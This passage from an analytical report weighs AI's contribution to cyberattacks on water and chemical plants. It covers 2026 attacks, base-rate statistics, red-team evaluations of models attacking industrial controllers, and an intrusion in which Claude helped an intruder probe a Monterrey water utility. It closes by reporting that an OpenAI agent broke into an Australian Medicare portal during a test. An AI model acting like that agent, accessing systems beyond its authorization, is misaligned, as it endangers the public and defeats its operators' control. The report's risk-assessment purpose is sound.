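The boil-water notices were also less serious than they sound. Clayton County, Georgia, issued a brief one after a pumping station failed, but the cyberattack in Minnesota led to none, according to Kurrant's *Minnesota Water Utilities Hit By Coordinated Cyberattack Statewide*. Utilities issue these notices as a precaution whenever pressure drops. Star Tribune's *‘Perfect storm’ led to Twin Cities suburban boil water advisory* describes one that ended after a day, when tests found no contaminants. It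 was one of 13 in Minnesota that year, all issued after a loss of pressure.

Nobody seems to have died or fallen ill from the attacks. *Hackers Target Water Systems in at Least Seven States*, a summary by George Mason University's Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, reports that officials had no evidence of unsafe drinking water. Coverage as late as November 2026 doesn't mention any deaths.

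Officials have been slower to say who was responsible. American intelligence agencies suspected Iran within days, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities* (2026). But DiMolfetta (2026) described a memo to the water industry that mentioned Iran without directly presenting evidence against it, in *CISA urges water utilities to take exposed systems down after Minnesota hacks*. McLaughlin (2026) reported on 12 August that no Iranian group had taken credit, in *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front in the Iran war?*, whereas Shah reports that the Cyber Av3ngers did. Such a claim is weak evidence because Iranian groups publicise attacks whose effects may be exaggerated or false, as Shah notes. By late November officials and outside experts still believed that Iran was behind the attacks, according to NPR's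 *The U.S. government is investigating Iranian ties* (2026).

### The objection from low base rates

Officials have long predicted this kind of disaster. In 2012 Leon Panetta, then the American defence secretary, warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" in which attackers might derail trains loaded with lethal chemicals or contaminate the water of major cities. Neither has happened in the fourteen years since.

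The political scientist Thomas Rid gave the best-known reply to such warnings in *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* (2012). He argued that an act of war has to be violent, political and a means to some end, and that no cyberattack on record met all three conditions. In his view, what people called cyberwar was sabotage, espionage or subversion, and he stressed that it had killed no one. In 2025, however, a London hospital trust said that a ransomware attack on its blood-testing provider had contributed to a patient's death. One death after decades of attacks is still very far from what Panetta described.

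In *Beyond Cyber-Doom* (2013), the communication scholar Sean Lawson compared predictions of cyber-doom with what had happened in blackouts, natural disasters and the wartime bombing of cities. People rarely panicked, and societies recovered better than planners had expected. He concluded that the predictions rested on a mistaken belief that modern societies are fragile.

The events of 2026 make the objection stronger than a bare count of zero would. Hostile states have had a motive for years, and at least one has apparently tried to poison a water supply. They have also had access. According to Hammer, American agencies reported in 2024 that the Chinese group Volt Typhoon had been inside some infrastructure networks, including water, for at least five years. The targets are also weak. Hammer cites an EPA finding that over 70 percent of the water systems it had inspected since September 2023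 violated basic cybersecurity requirements. Then in 2026 a country at war with the United States apparently attacked dozens of these systems in two days, and the best-known result was that a small town had to save water for a few hours. If it were easy to kill people this way, someone should have done it by now.

This is a good argument against the claim that a mass poisoning is easy or overdue, but a weaker one against the more modest claim that it is possible though unlikely. Rid's argument is mainly about what counts as war, and a gas leak that killed 60 people could be sabotage by his definition and a catastrophe by the one used here. Lawson's evidence has a similar limit, since the societies that recovered from bombing and earthquakes had usually lost many more than 50 people. He gives good reason to doubt that a cyberattack would make a country collapse, but little reason to doubt that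 one could kill a few hundred people in one city.

### What 25 quiet years can show

Assume that no attack or AI system has caused a catastrophe in a water or chemical system in the past 25 years. If the chance of one is *p* in every year, and the years are independent of each other, then the chance of getting through all 25 without a catastrophe is (1 − *p*)²⁵. The results for a few values of *p* are:

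| Yearly chance of a catastrophe | Chance of 25 years without one |
|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 0.4% |
| 1 in 10 | 7% |
| 1 in 100 | 78% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 97.5% |
| 1 in 1 million | 99.998% |

A yearly chance of 1 in 5 is nearly impossible to reconcile with the record, and 1 in 10 looks doubtful. But the record provides little evidence for choosing among smaller values. A quiet 25 years is only 1.25 times as likely at a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 as at 1 in 100, so someone who was unsure between the two beforehand should still be unsure.

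Statisticians often turn this into an upper bound by finding the *p* at which 25 years without an event would have only a 1-in-20 chance. Setting (1 − *p*)²⁵ equal to 0.05 gives a *p* of about 11.3 percent a year. A shortcut called the rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of years without an event, gives 3/25, or 12 percent. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

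That 12 percent is roughly the highest risk consistent with the record at the usual 95 percent standard, not an estimate of the risk. Every smaller value, down to zero, fits the record better.

Estimating *p* requires a prior, which is an assumption about how plausible each value of *p* was before anyone looked at the record. The 18th-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace treated every value between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. His rule adds one to the number of events and two to the number of years, as if there had been one extra year with a catastrophe and one without, then divides the first total by the second. The result is 1/27, or about 3.7 percent a year.

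Many people find Laplace's assumption too pessimistic for rare events, because it treats a yearly chance above 50 percent as just as plausible as one below. A common alternative, named after the statistician Harold Jeffreys, puts more weight on low rates. The version for events that occur at some average rate over time adds half an event to the count and nothing to the years, which gives 0.5/25, or 2 percent a year. The less likely high values raise that average considerably, and the median of the resulting distribution is only about 0.9 percent.

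So the same 25 years yield an estimate of 2 percent or 3.7 percent depending on the prior, and the difference has nothing to do with water or chemicals. The choice of prior would hardly matter with thousands of years of data, but it largely determines an estimate based on 25 years and no events.

Suppose the invented country has also had 25 years without a catastrophe, and that a catastrophe there would still cost $5.9 billion on average. When the yearly chance was 1 in 1,000, the expected loss was $5.9 million a year. It rises to $118 million at 2 percent, about $219 million at 3.7 percent, and $708 million at 12 percent. If the government mistook the 12 percent bound for the actual risk, the restriction on AI models that looked like a bad bargain earlier would now seem worth its $500 million a year. An official who wants the restriction could mislead people this way even while quoting the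 bound accurately.

Sceptics can misuse the record too. By the rule of three, they would need 3,000 years without a catastrophe to bring the upper bound on the annual chance down to 1 in 1,000. The true chance may well be that low or lower, but that belief has to rest on something other than the record, such as the physical limits on an overdose or a model of the steps an attacker would have to complete.

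### Why the number of water systems doesn't change the bound

One reply to this calculation is that it leaves out most of the data. The United States has about 152,000 water systems, and none has had a catastrophe of this kind in 25 years. That makes 3.8 million system-years without one, which seems far more reassuring than 25 years.

For one town it is. The rule of three gives 3 divided by 3.8 million, so the yearly chance for an average system is at most about 1 in 1.3 million. But the national question is whether a catastrophe happens at any of the 152,000 systems, and the chance for each one has to be multiplied by 152,000 to answer it. The result is 12 percent again:

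3 / (152,000 × 25) × 152,000 = 3/25

The number of systems cancels out, whether there are 1,000 or a million, because dividing the country into more systems lowers the bound for each one proportionally.

The prior behind Laplace's rule looks merely cautious for a whole country but is absurd for a single small town. Applying the rule to each system separately would give every waterworks in the country an annual probability of 1/27, which implies about 5,600 catastrophes a year.

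The calculation also wrongly treats the systems as similar and independent. Most of the 152,000 serve too few people for contaminated water to kill 50, so the national risk from contamination is concentrated in a much smaller number of large systems. Where hundreds of utilities share one controller, a year without an incident at any of them is closer to one observation than to hundreds.

### What else the record cannot settle

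The figure of zero holds only if the comparison group excludes accidents. In China, explosions killed 173 people at a chemical warehouse in Tianjin in 2015 and 78 at a chemical plant in Xiangshui in 2019. Those two events alone give a worldwide rate of 8 percent a year over 25 years. Neither involved an attacker or an AI system, so that rate is not direct evidence about misuse. It is more relevant to errors in running a plant, because an AI model could fail in some of the same ways as a bad manager.

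A narrower group makes the bound useless. Chatbots that can write working computer code have been widely available for only about four years. If no catastrophe occurs in four years, the exact formula gives an upper bound of 53 percent a year, which is so high that people would accept it without a calculation.

Another option is to count attacks instead of years. None of the 51 attacks in the CSIS tally caused a catastrophe, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 6 percent on the chance of catastrophe per attack. But the attacks seem to have come from one campaign that used similar methods on similar equipment, and the same reason might explain why none of them killed anyone. If the attackers never tried to kill anyone, the 51 attacks are weak evidence about what would happen if they did.

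Conditions have also changed within the 25 years. Utilities have connected more equipment to the internet, and attackers now seem more willing to cause physical damage. A record that ends in 2025 would not include the attack on the night of 11 October 2026, when intruders changed the settings of refrigerators and freezers at about 700 shops and other commercial sites in France. Some went from −27°C to more than 50°C, and Le Monde counted at least 15 fires, according to the Greek newspaper Proto Thema (*Οι χάκερ του Ιράν χτυπούν πλέον πραγματικές υποδομές*). France officially blamed the IRGC.

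American officials are also investigating whether Iran was behind breaches of up to 50 commercial ships, including a liquefied natural gas tanker. NPR reports that in some cases the intruders moved from the ships' office systems to the devices that run physical equipment, though the FBI and Coast Guard knew of no disruption or danger to crews. Yossi Karadi, the head of Israel's cyber agency, assumes that his enemy in the next war will be "a better one", as quoted in NDTV's *Iran Dials Up Cyber Attack Pressure, Targets Supermarkets, Water Systems*.

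Change can also favour the defender. Most of the attacks described here relied on missing or default passwords, which a utility can fix cheaply. AI might speed up repairs as well as attacks. McLaughlin reports on a project, with funding from the American defence research agency DARPA, to train AI agents to defend water systems. Cases in which an attacker used AI, such as the intrusion in Monterrey, Mexico, are better evidence of which side the change favours than anything from before 2023.

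Unreported incidents make the low incident counts unreliable. State officials told McLaughlin that they still lacked a clear view of local water systems, and a utility that finds a stopped pump may restart it without learning why it stopped. A mass-casualty event would be much harder to miss, so the count of zero catastrophes is probably more accurate than any count of minor attacks. Investigators could still get the cause wrong, especially if an intruder's changes looked like bad maintenance.

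Perhaps the most serious gap in the historical record is that it leaves out attacks that were possible but were deterred or postponed. A government with access to a foreign waterworks may leave it alone because it fears retaliation or is saving the access for a war. Volt Typhoon's long stay inside American networks looks like an example. If so, the peacetime record is a poor guide to what would happen in the first week of a war over Taiwan.

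The summer of 2026 tested this idea to some extent, because the United States and Iran were already fighting. Shah argues that the attackers were opportunists who wanted to frighten the public, and that the attacks were neither sophisticated nor well planned. If she is right, nobody died because the attackers had modest aims and skill. She also thinks Iran's leaders may not have ordered the attacks, since the war had damaged their communications and power had passed to lower levels. That possibility is less comforting, because deterrence depends on leaders being able to control their own hackers.

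Fear of retaliation has no effect on a runaway AI system or on a model that picks a bad chlorine dose. The 25 years contain hardly any relevant experience with either, because utilities had few such systems.

### Two ways to read a near miss

Analysts have no catastrophes to count, so they look at near misses, in which some protections failed and others prevented serious harm. Each near miss is therefore evidence for two opposite conclusions, that the site is less safe than people thought and that its design works.

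Hot gas damaged the rubber seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets on several flights before 1986, but the shuttle returned safely each time. Managers wrongly took this as a sign that the seals had a safety margin. On a cold morning in January 1986, a seal failed completely, and the seven people aboard Challenger died. The seals were never supposed to burn, so managers should have counted the earlier damage as a failure even though nobody was hurt.

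Triton can be read either way. An intruder reached the plant's safety controllers, which were supposed to be out of reach. But when something went wrong inside the controllers, they shut the plant down, as engineers design such equipment to do. Blood storage sites in France had a similar escape in 2026, when, according to Proto Thema, intruders raised the temperature settings on the cooling equipment to dangerous levels and alarms went off.

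The worrying reading of the American water attacks begins with how little had changed since Aliquippa. Federal agencies described the weakness in 2023 and warned about it again in April 2026, yet attackers still found more than 100 exposed systems in July. TechRadar's *'We need to stop confusing compliance with security'* cites a study by the security company Securin, which found 791 controllers of one affected model still reachable online on 17 November, almost four months after the attacks. The FBI and EPA also reported that at least one organisation found that somebody had altered the programs on its controllers at several sites, though this got less attention than the stopped pumps. Unlike a lockout, which a crew notices immediately, a changed program may go unnoticed until the equipment does something odd.

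Braham's crew restored the flow so quickly that, even without the city's water tower, the taps would have been dry for only part of a day. That would have been unpleasant but far less serious than 50 deaths. The incident looked more dangerous in news reports. *FBI investigates as Michigan joins Minnesota in reporting cyberattacks on its water systems* (Michigan Public, 2026) reported that for a time the city could supply only what was in the tower. *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town's water plant* (Stengle and Tucker, 2026), an Associated Press story in Fortune, carried a headline crediting the tower alone with saving the town.

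The reassuring reading is supported by evidence that more than luck limited the damage. Crews in different cities, with different equipment, took over by hand and kept the water flowing. Shah credits manual overrides and backup supplies with preventing severe flooding or contamination. The FBI and EPA also found that the damage at each site depended partly on whether staff could switch to manual operation, as one would expect if manual operation provided real protection.

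Both readings can be right, and an example with invented numbers shows how. Suppose an attack on a waterworks in the invented country causes a catastrophe only if three protections all fail: the login on the controller, the crew's ability to take over by hand, and a physical limit such as a small dosing pump. If each fails independently 1 time in 20, then 1 attack in 8,000 causes a catastrophe.

Now a wave like the one in 2026 arrives, in which the logins fail at every site the attackers try and every crew copes. Someone who looks only at the logins raises their estimated failure rate to 1 in 1 and gets 1 catastrophe per 400 attacks. Someone who looks only at the crews might lower their estimated failure rate from 1 in 20 to 1 in 60 and get 1 per 24,000. Using both pieces of evidence gives 1 per 1,200. The wave therefore raises the estimated risk, though much less than the logins alone would.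 If the estimated failure rate for the crews had fallen further, the overall estimate could have fallen too.

The 2026 attacks didn't change the figure for the physical limit, because the attackers mostly locked operators out and don't appear to have ordered dangerous doses. The crews also faced one of the easier failures to spot, a stopped pump. Filters that let a parasite through, as in Milwaukee, are harder to spot because they can keep delivering water at normal pressure.

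## Estimating what AI adds to a human attacker

As far as anyone knows, nearly every recorded attack happened without AI, so the historical record can't show how much AI helps attackers. The direct evidence, most of it from 2026, consists of laboratory tests, several of them by security vendors, and a few field cases in which intruders used AI against industrial targets.

### Four ways AI could raise the rate

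AI could enable attacks by people who have a motive but lack the skill. It could let each attacker make more attempts, since software can work through a list of targets overnight. It could speed up each attempt, leaving staff less time to respond. It could also help an attacker understand a plant well enough to choose a command that does serious damage.

Suppose the invented country suffers eight attacks on its waterworks each year. Each one causes a catastrophe only if the login, the crew and the physical limit all fail, which happens 1 time in 8,000. The yearly chance of a catastrophe is then 1 in 1,000, and AI could change it in several ways:

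- If AI doubles the number of equally dangerous attacks, the chance rises to 1 in 500.
- If the new attackers only want to lock some screens and boast about it, the chance hardly changes.
- If attacks become so fast that the crew fails 1 time in 10 instead of 1 in 20, the chance is again 1 in 500.
- If attackers learn to pick sites with weak physical limits, and those limits fail 1 time in 4, the chance rises to 1 in 200.

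Understanding the plant has the most room to raise the risk in this example.

The number of attackers depends on motive as well as skill. The analyst Paddy Harrington argues in TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes* that organised criminals want money and see hurting people as bad for business. Katell Thielemann of the research firm Gartner worries more about activists and other determined people, because AI can analyse technical drawings and process manuals that are already public. Neither measures how much AI helps attackers. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, recommend that regulators require AI developers to report how much uplift their models provide, which would help fill this gap.

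### Cooling Tower

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system. The attack has seven steps and begins after the intruder has gained access to the network. Some steps involve ordinary computers, not industrial equipment. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models from August 2024 to February 2026. The most recent ones averaged 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps, and the best run reached three.

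In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, a new model from the AI company Anthropic, also failed to finish Cooling Tower. It had just become the first model to complete AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* cautions that the failure didn't necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it got stuck on the ordinary computers.

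In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview became the first model to complete Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Any reassurance from the April failure therefore lasted only about a month. AISI doesn't appear to have published a later result for Cooling Tower.

Three successes in ten attempts show that the model can complete the attack, but they are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. An attacker with hundreds of targets might not need a reliable model, though each failed attempt could expose him.

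The simulation had no active defenders and no defensive software, and the model was not penalised for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI said it therefore couldn't tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. These omissions matter more for a large chemical plant than for a small waterworks, which may have little defence anyway. But the simulation also had no crew that could switch to manual control, as crews did in the American water attacks of 2026.

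Defenders might also detect an AI attack early. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on AI export controls and cybersecurity, cites a view from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that attacks by current models tend to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. In tests for *AgentCyberRange* (2026), models likewise left warning signals, and their results varied a lot from run to run. But Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*, reports that Paul Shaver of the security firm Armadin thinks AI agents can already explore a network without necessarily triggering alerts. Warning signals also help only if somebody is watching for them, and a small utility may have nobody doing so at night.

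### How much time AI saves

The consulting firm Booz Allen, which sells cybersecurity services, ran a larger test in its Virginia laboratory. It built a network to stand in for a factory, with hundreds of devices, real controllers and a robotic arm. The models knew the network's boundaries but had no documents about the equipment. They met all eight of the firm's objectives, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026), and in the last test they took control of the arm and moved it.

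One run went from the edge of the network to the control system in just over 16 minutes. The models mostly relied on default passwords and ordinary functions of the equipment, which a skilled engineer could also have used. The models saved time, because a single run combined work that used to take several specialists days.

This is good evidence that AI makes attacks faster, but speed matters more at some sites than at others. Stored water gives waterworks staff hours to respond no matter how quickly the intruder got in, whereas chemical plant staff may have to depend on the safety system.

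The test provides less evidence about how reliable such attacks would be, because a list of objectives met doesn't show how often the models failed along the way. A person also had to approve each physical action, and moving a robotic arm falls far short of causing an accident. One controller initially rejected a stop command, and a local setting prevented a model from starting a motor remotely.

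### Tests on real controllers

In September 2026 the security company Forescout reported that AI could, with a lot of help from researchers, adapt a known attack on one model of controller to work on a similar one. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the first model the researchers tried, crashed the controller but couldn't take it over. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded after the researchers steered it past false leads. When it then tried to improve the attack, it left the controller unusable. Daniel dos Santos of Forescout told Cybersecurity Dive that the AI needed a researcher's help "to focus on what to exploit and how".

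The job took 8 hours and 32 minutes and used $535.74 worth of AI, according to ITPro's *Security researchers warn of AI-powered PLC attacks in wake of Siemens advisories*. TechRadar's *AI is getting closer to being able to exploit OT* gives both the cost and the heavy human input as reasons why such attacks are impractical for criminals. The cost is a weak reason, since a few hundred dollars wouldn't deter a ransomware gang, let alone a government. The need for an expert is a better one. Because the test relied on an expert, it is evidence that AI speeds up skilled people but provides little evidence about beginners.

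AI's need for expert help seems to be falling. When Forescout tested 50 models in 2025, 55 percent failed basic tasks in researching software flaws and 93 percent failed to turn a flaw into a working attack. All the models in its 2026 benchmark completed the research tasks, and half produced a simple attack on their own, according to Black Hat Middle East and Africa's *Have AI agents moved from assistants to autonomous hackers?* Mythos Preview, available by September, was also a more capable attacker than Opus 4.6. It had averaged 22 of the 32 steps on AISI's corporate network, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

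Taking over a controller doesn't by itself disturb the process it runs. In *PLCBench*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could go from taking over a controller to disturbing its process. They connected four commercial controllers to simulations of four industrial processes, such as filling and heating tanks, and ran five AI models three times on each combination. The AI began with a network connection to the controller, a description of the process and a harmful condition to bring about, such as a tank that was both too full and too hot. It had to work out how to communicate with the controller and which of its stored values affected the process.

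In 75 of the 240 runs, or 31 percent, the AI produced the harmful condition and kept it going for 30 seconds. The other runs stopped earlier:

| Furthest point the AI reached | Runs |
|---|---|
| No valid reading from the controller | 98 |
| A reading, but no change to a value that affects the process | 5 |
| A relevant change, but no lasting disturbance | 22 |
| A disturbance of at least 5 seconds | 40 |
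| The full harmful condition for 30 seconds | 75 |

Two of the four controllers accounted for 96 of the 98 earliest failures, because the AI struggled to communicate with them. It had little trouble communicating with the other two. Zhou and colleagues warn plant owners not to rely on an unfamiliar protocol for protection, since an AI can work it out by trial and error.

Trial and error also made up for some missing knowledge of the process. In matched tests on two of the controllers, the AI's success rate after a relevant change was 44 percent with less detailed readings and 64 percent with more detailed ones. An intruder at a working plant could experiment like this only until somebody noticed.

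Zhou and colleagues didn't test how operators would respond or whether equipment would break, and they deliberately left the controllers open to changes. Thirty seconds is too short to do much harm at a waterworks with a storage tank. Thirty seconds could matter more in a fast chemical reaction, but a real plant should have a safety system independent of the controller, which the experiment lacked.

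### The Frenos study of attack plans

Planning an attack takes different skills from operating a controller. In October 2026, the security company Frenos published the largest test of planning so far. Frenos advertises a platform that uses AI to simulate break-ins at industrial sites (Frenos, 2026), so it stands to gain if customers find the results alarming.

Each model received information about the target, the intruder's existing access, the available actions and the goal. It had to arrange the actions into a workable plan, and Frenos checked in a simulator whether the plan would have reached the goal. The company ran 16,980 tests, most of which asked for a single decision, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*. Only 2,520 asked for a complete plan.

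Key4biz's *L’AI pronta ad elaborare piani di attacco a reti elettriche e idriche* reports that Frenos tested six frontier models, which scored 92.9, 91.9, 89.5, 31.9, 18.8 and 17.9 percent, and four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The best foreign open-weight model scored 36.2 percent and the best American one 5.2 percent. Sabin's account makes it sound as if the best performers weren't frontier models, because it says that three of the ten models succeeded about 90 percent of the time and then that three "at the frontier" managed only 17.9 to 31.9 percent.

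The 90 percent figure applies to three of the ten models. Even among the frontier models, the best score was about five times the worst. Frenos didn't name the models, so outsiders can't tell whether the low-scoring ones were older, less capable or refusing to help.

A high score means a model can arrange the steps of an attack after someone has supplied them. Even then, some plans left out a necessary step or assumed access that the intruder didn't have. Frenos didn't show that any model could find a real target or break into one. Harry Thomas, its chief technology officer, told Sabin that better tools might have raised the scores, because the researchers used a relatively simple setup. That is plausible, but the study didn't test it.

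The open-weight scores affect how many attackers could get AI help, because a company can ban someone who misuses its service but can't take back a model that people have already downloaded. AISI found in 2025 that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed models in hacking skill, and that the gap later narrowed. Its comparison didn't cover the more recent jump by Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so the gap may have widened again. *Sovereign by necessity?* concludes that closed models are no longer the only ones that can break into weakly defended company networks without human help. If open-weight models keep catching up, safeguards that depend on controlling access may protect utilities for only months.

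### The Monterrey intrusion and the August 2026 warning

The best-documented case of an attacker using AI against a water utility occurred in Mexico. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unidentified intruder broke into several government organisations, including the utility that serves Monterrey. The security company Gambit recovered the intruder's files, and Dragos analysed more than 350 of them. According to Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, the intruder used Claude for most of the technical work and OpenAI's GPT models to process the data.

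The intruder got into the utility's office network in January and told Claude to explore it. Claude picked out a server that connected the office to the control system and rated it an important target. The intruder then ordered an attack on the server, and Claude's large automated attempt to guess the password failed. Dragos found no evidence that the intruder reached the control system, and there is no report of a stopped pump or an injury. The confirmed harm from the wider campaign was the theft of government data and civilian records.

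According to Dragos, the Monterrey intruder had no earlier plan to attack industrial equipment and showed no meaningful knowledge of it. AI led someone who was stealing data to try to reach a water utility's controls, which makes this the clearest real example of AI adding to the number of people who attack such systems. Claude also wrote and kept revising a 17,000-line program for the intrusion, so work that would normally take days or weeks took hours. The methods were well known, and Dragos concluded that current models don't give attackers any new capability specific to industrial systems.

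The US National Security Agency (NSA), CISA, the FBI, the Department of Energy (DOE) and the EPA gave a broader warning in August 2026. Their *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* describes attackers who were using AI to write tools for breaking into a common family of controllers, and disguising the tools as monitoring software. The most heavily targeted industries included water and chemicals, and some of the controllers were safety models, the type of equipment intruders reached in the Triton attack.

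The agencies judged that the attackers were probably studying sites and preparing to disrupt them later. They also wrote that AI dramatically reduces the time and expertise needed to develop such tools. They listed safety incidents and equipment damage among the possible results, but didn't report that either had happened. The agencies' access to secret intelligence gives their judgment some weight, but they published no figures showing how many of these attackers could have managed without AI, or how much longer they would have taken.

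Nobody has publicly linked AI to the American water attacks of 2026 either, or to an attack that shut down a British gas-turbine plant for four days, according to Help Net Security. There is therefore no confirmed physical harm from AI-assisted attacks on water and chemical systems. Investigators could be missing some cases, since a command to a controller looks the same whether a person or an AI wrote it.

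### The objection that attackers lack process knowledge

Sceptics say attackers have always been able to write code and send commands but lack process knowledge, meaning an understanding of which change will break a plant. They think this is why nobody has been hurt. If they are right, a model that writes code faster does little to make a catastrophe more likely.

Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* argues that attackers are held back by a lack of know-how, drawing on a review of the second quarter of 2026 by the security company Kaspersky. The review covers about forty attacks on industrial organisations, only a handful of which reached the machinery. Kaspersky's researchers described many recent attempts as "timid, lazy, or clumsy".

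An attack on an Israeli food producer was one of the few that worked. An intruder changed settings in the refrigeration system so that liquid carbon dioxide flooded the compressors and destroyed them, and engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. Anyone with the same access could have changed a setting, but this intruder apparently knew that liquid would ruin the compressors. Profero, which handled the response, attributed the attack to a group directed by the Iranian state.

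ZionSiphon, a malicious program aimed at Israeli water treatment and desalination plants, was a failure by comparison. The security company Darktrace found that an error in the program's check for its target makes it delete itself. The code meant to raise chlorine levels and water pressure only added text to a file. Only the part that spread the program to other computers worked.

Help Net Security treats both cases as evidence for the objection, but ZionSiphon is weak evidence. A coding error made the program delete itself, and AI is good at finding such errors. Its developers may also have lacked process knowledge, but the program failed before that could matter. Even a working version would have faced the physical limits on an overdose.

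The refrigeration attack supports the objection better, but it also shows that some attackers already have the knowledge. According to TechTarget, Dragos has found several other groups acquiring it by studying how industrial processes respond to commands and how to disrupt them. The objection is therefore a much stronger answer to fears about amateurs with chatbots than to fears about states, which can hire engineers.

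People who worry about AI reply that it could give this knowledge to attackers who lack it. Help Net Security describes an intrusion in Monterrey as an early example, in which Claude explained the importance of an industrial gateway to an intruder who hadn't known it was there. Kaspersky's researchers expect the problem to grow because industrial companies are asking public models technical questions, and they think attackers will eventually benefit from the knowledge that accumulates in those models.

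The Monterrey case supports only a small part of this reply. Recognising the gateway revealed where the control system was, but not what to do with it. Because the intruder never got past the login, the case provides no evidence on whether Claude could have chosen a damaging command.

The laboratory tests mostly leave the same question open. Frenos gave the models a goal and a list of possible actions. Zhou and colleagues told them which harmful condition to produce, whereas the intruder in Israel had to know what would destroy a compressor. The Booz Allen test came a little closer to answering it. Without any documents about the site, one model recognised that a protective relay, which triggers a power cut-off when it senses a fault, was critical to safety. But none of these tests required a model to work out which change at an unfamiliar plant would injure people despite the safety system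 and the crew. Such a test would help settle the dispute, although researchers would have good reason to keep the details secret.

AI models can probably give an attacker some useful information, because they are trained on the kind of text found in process engineering textbooks and manuals. That training is less likely to cover the peculiarities of a particular site, such as a modified pipe or a backup valve that nobody recorded. Trial and error can reveal some of these, as it did in the *PLCBench* experiments, but at a real plant it takes time and may alert the staff.

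This evidence strongly supports the claim that AI speeds up skilled attackers. It includes one good example of AI drawing in a newcomer, but little to show that AI can teach a newcomer how to cause a disaster. AI probably increases the number of attempts, since the tools are cheap and work quickly, but nobody has published a count that separates AI-assisted attempts from the rest.

### What AI does for defenders

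Defenders can use the same models to find weaknesses before an intruder does. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how the institute's engineers had models search its own research platform for unsafe settings. Dragos has also tested frontier AI on its own security platform. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) reports that OpenAI offers approved defenders a version of GPT-5.5 that helps them understand unfamiliar code and check repairs.

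AI can also help to spot intruders, though the results are mixed. *Large Language Models as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems* (2026) tested a general-purpose model on sorting industrial network messages into normal and critical. On two public datasets, the model did about as well as software trained for the task, and it pointed to the evidence for each decision so that a person could check it. But a real intrusion can involve many small steps that look harmless individually. Security Today's *AI Models Struggle to Defend Against Cyberattacks* (2026) reports that the security company Simbian tested 11 models on detecting such sequences, and none passed. Simbian set the pass mark itself, so it is hard to judge how far the models fell short.

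Finding a flaw benefits an attacker immediately, but it benefits a utility only after someone fixes it. Many operators are short of staff and money, and testing or upgrading their equipment can interrupt service, as Sabin notes. Many controllers stayed exposed for years after federal warnings, and a better tool for finding flaws wouldn't have changed that.

Small utilities may gain more from people who can do the repairs. Cybersecurity Dive reports that at the end of August 2026 the White House launched Project Watershed 250, which brings in private security experts to help water utilities protect their control systems. AI could let each expert cover more sites by matching a utility's equipment against known weaknesses, as long as someone checks the results.

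The cheapest repairs could offset much of what AI adds. In the invented country, if logins failed to stop 1 attack in 40 instead of 1 in 20, that would cancel out a doubling in the number of attacks. Some utilities could achieve this by replacing default passwords. In Monterrey, a decent password was enough to keep the intruder out of the control system.

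## Judging whether an AI system could cause the harm without being told to

Misuse of AI requires someone who wants to do damage, but an AI system could also cause damage without anyone intending it. An agent could stray into a plant's systems while working on something else, or a model that the plant chose to use could set a bad dose. Evidence about hackers' motives and skills is therefore of little use in estimating how often either might happen.

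### What an unintended disaster would need

A runaway agent or a faulty plant model can cause a catastrophe only if four conditions are met: a goal or an error leads to a dangerous action, the AI has access to the equipment, it is able to do harm with that equipment, and everyone who could stop it fails or acts too late. The two differ in how easily they meet these conditions.

| Condition | Agent from outside the plant | Model installed in the plant |
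|---|---|---|
| Goal or error | A task or a search that strays toward the plant | A faulty sensor, or conditions unlike the training data |
| Access | A route into the control system | Comes with the job, if the model controls equipment |
| Ability | Skill at breaking in and operating unfamiliar controllers | Very little, since one wrong number may be enough |
| Failure to stop it | The agent's operators and the plant's staff both miss it | The crew trusts the model, and the safety system fails or doesn't exist |

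An AI agent can do harm without any goal that concerns the plant. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes a similar case involving people in its guide to securing industrial control systems. A natural gas utility hired consultants to test the security of its office network. The testers strayed into a part of the network connected directly to the control system, and their test locked up that system. The utility couldn't send gas through its pipelines for four hours. An AI agent doing the same job could make the same mistake.

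### Agents that broke into outside systems in 2026

The best-documented cases of agents entering other organisations' systems without authorization all date from 2026. In the case closest to ordinary office work, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 19 June. OpenAI had asked it to research public spending on medicine as part of an internal test, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models and had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency.

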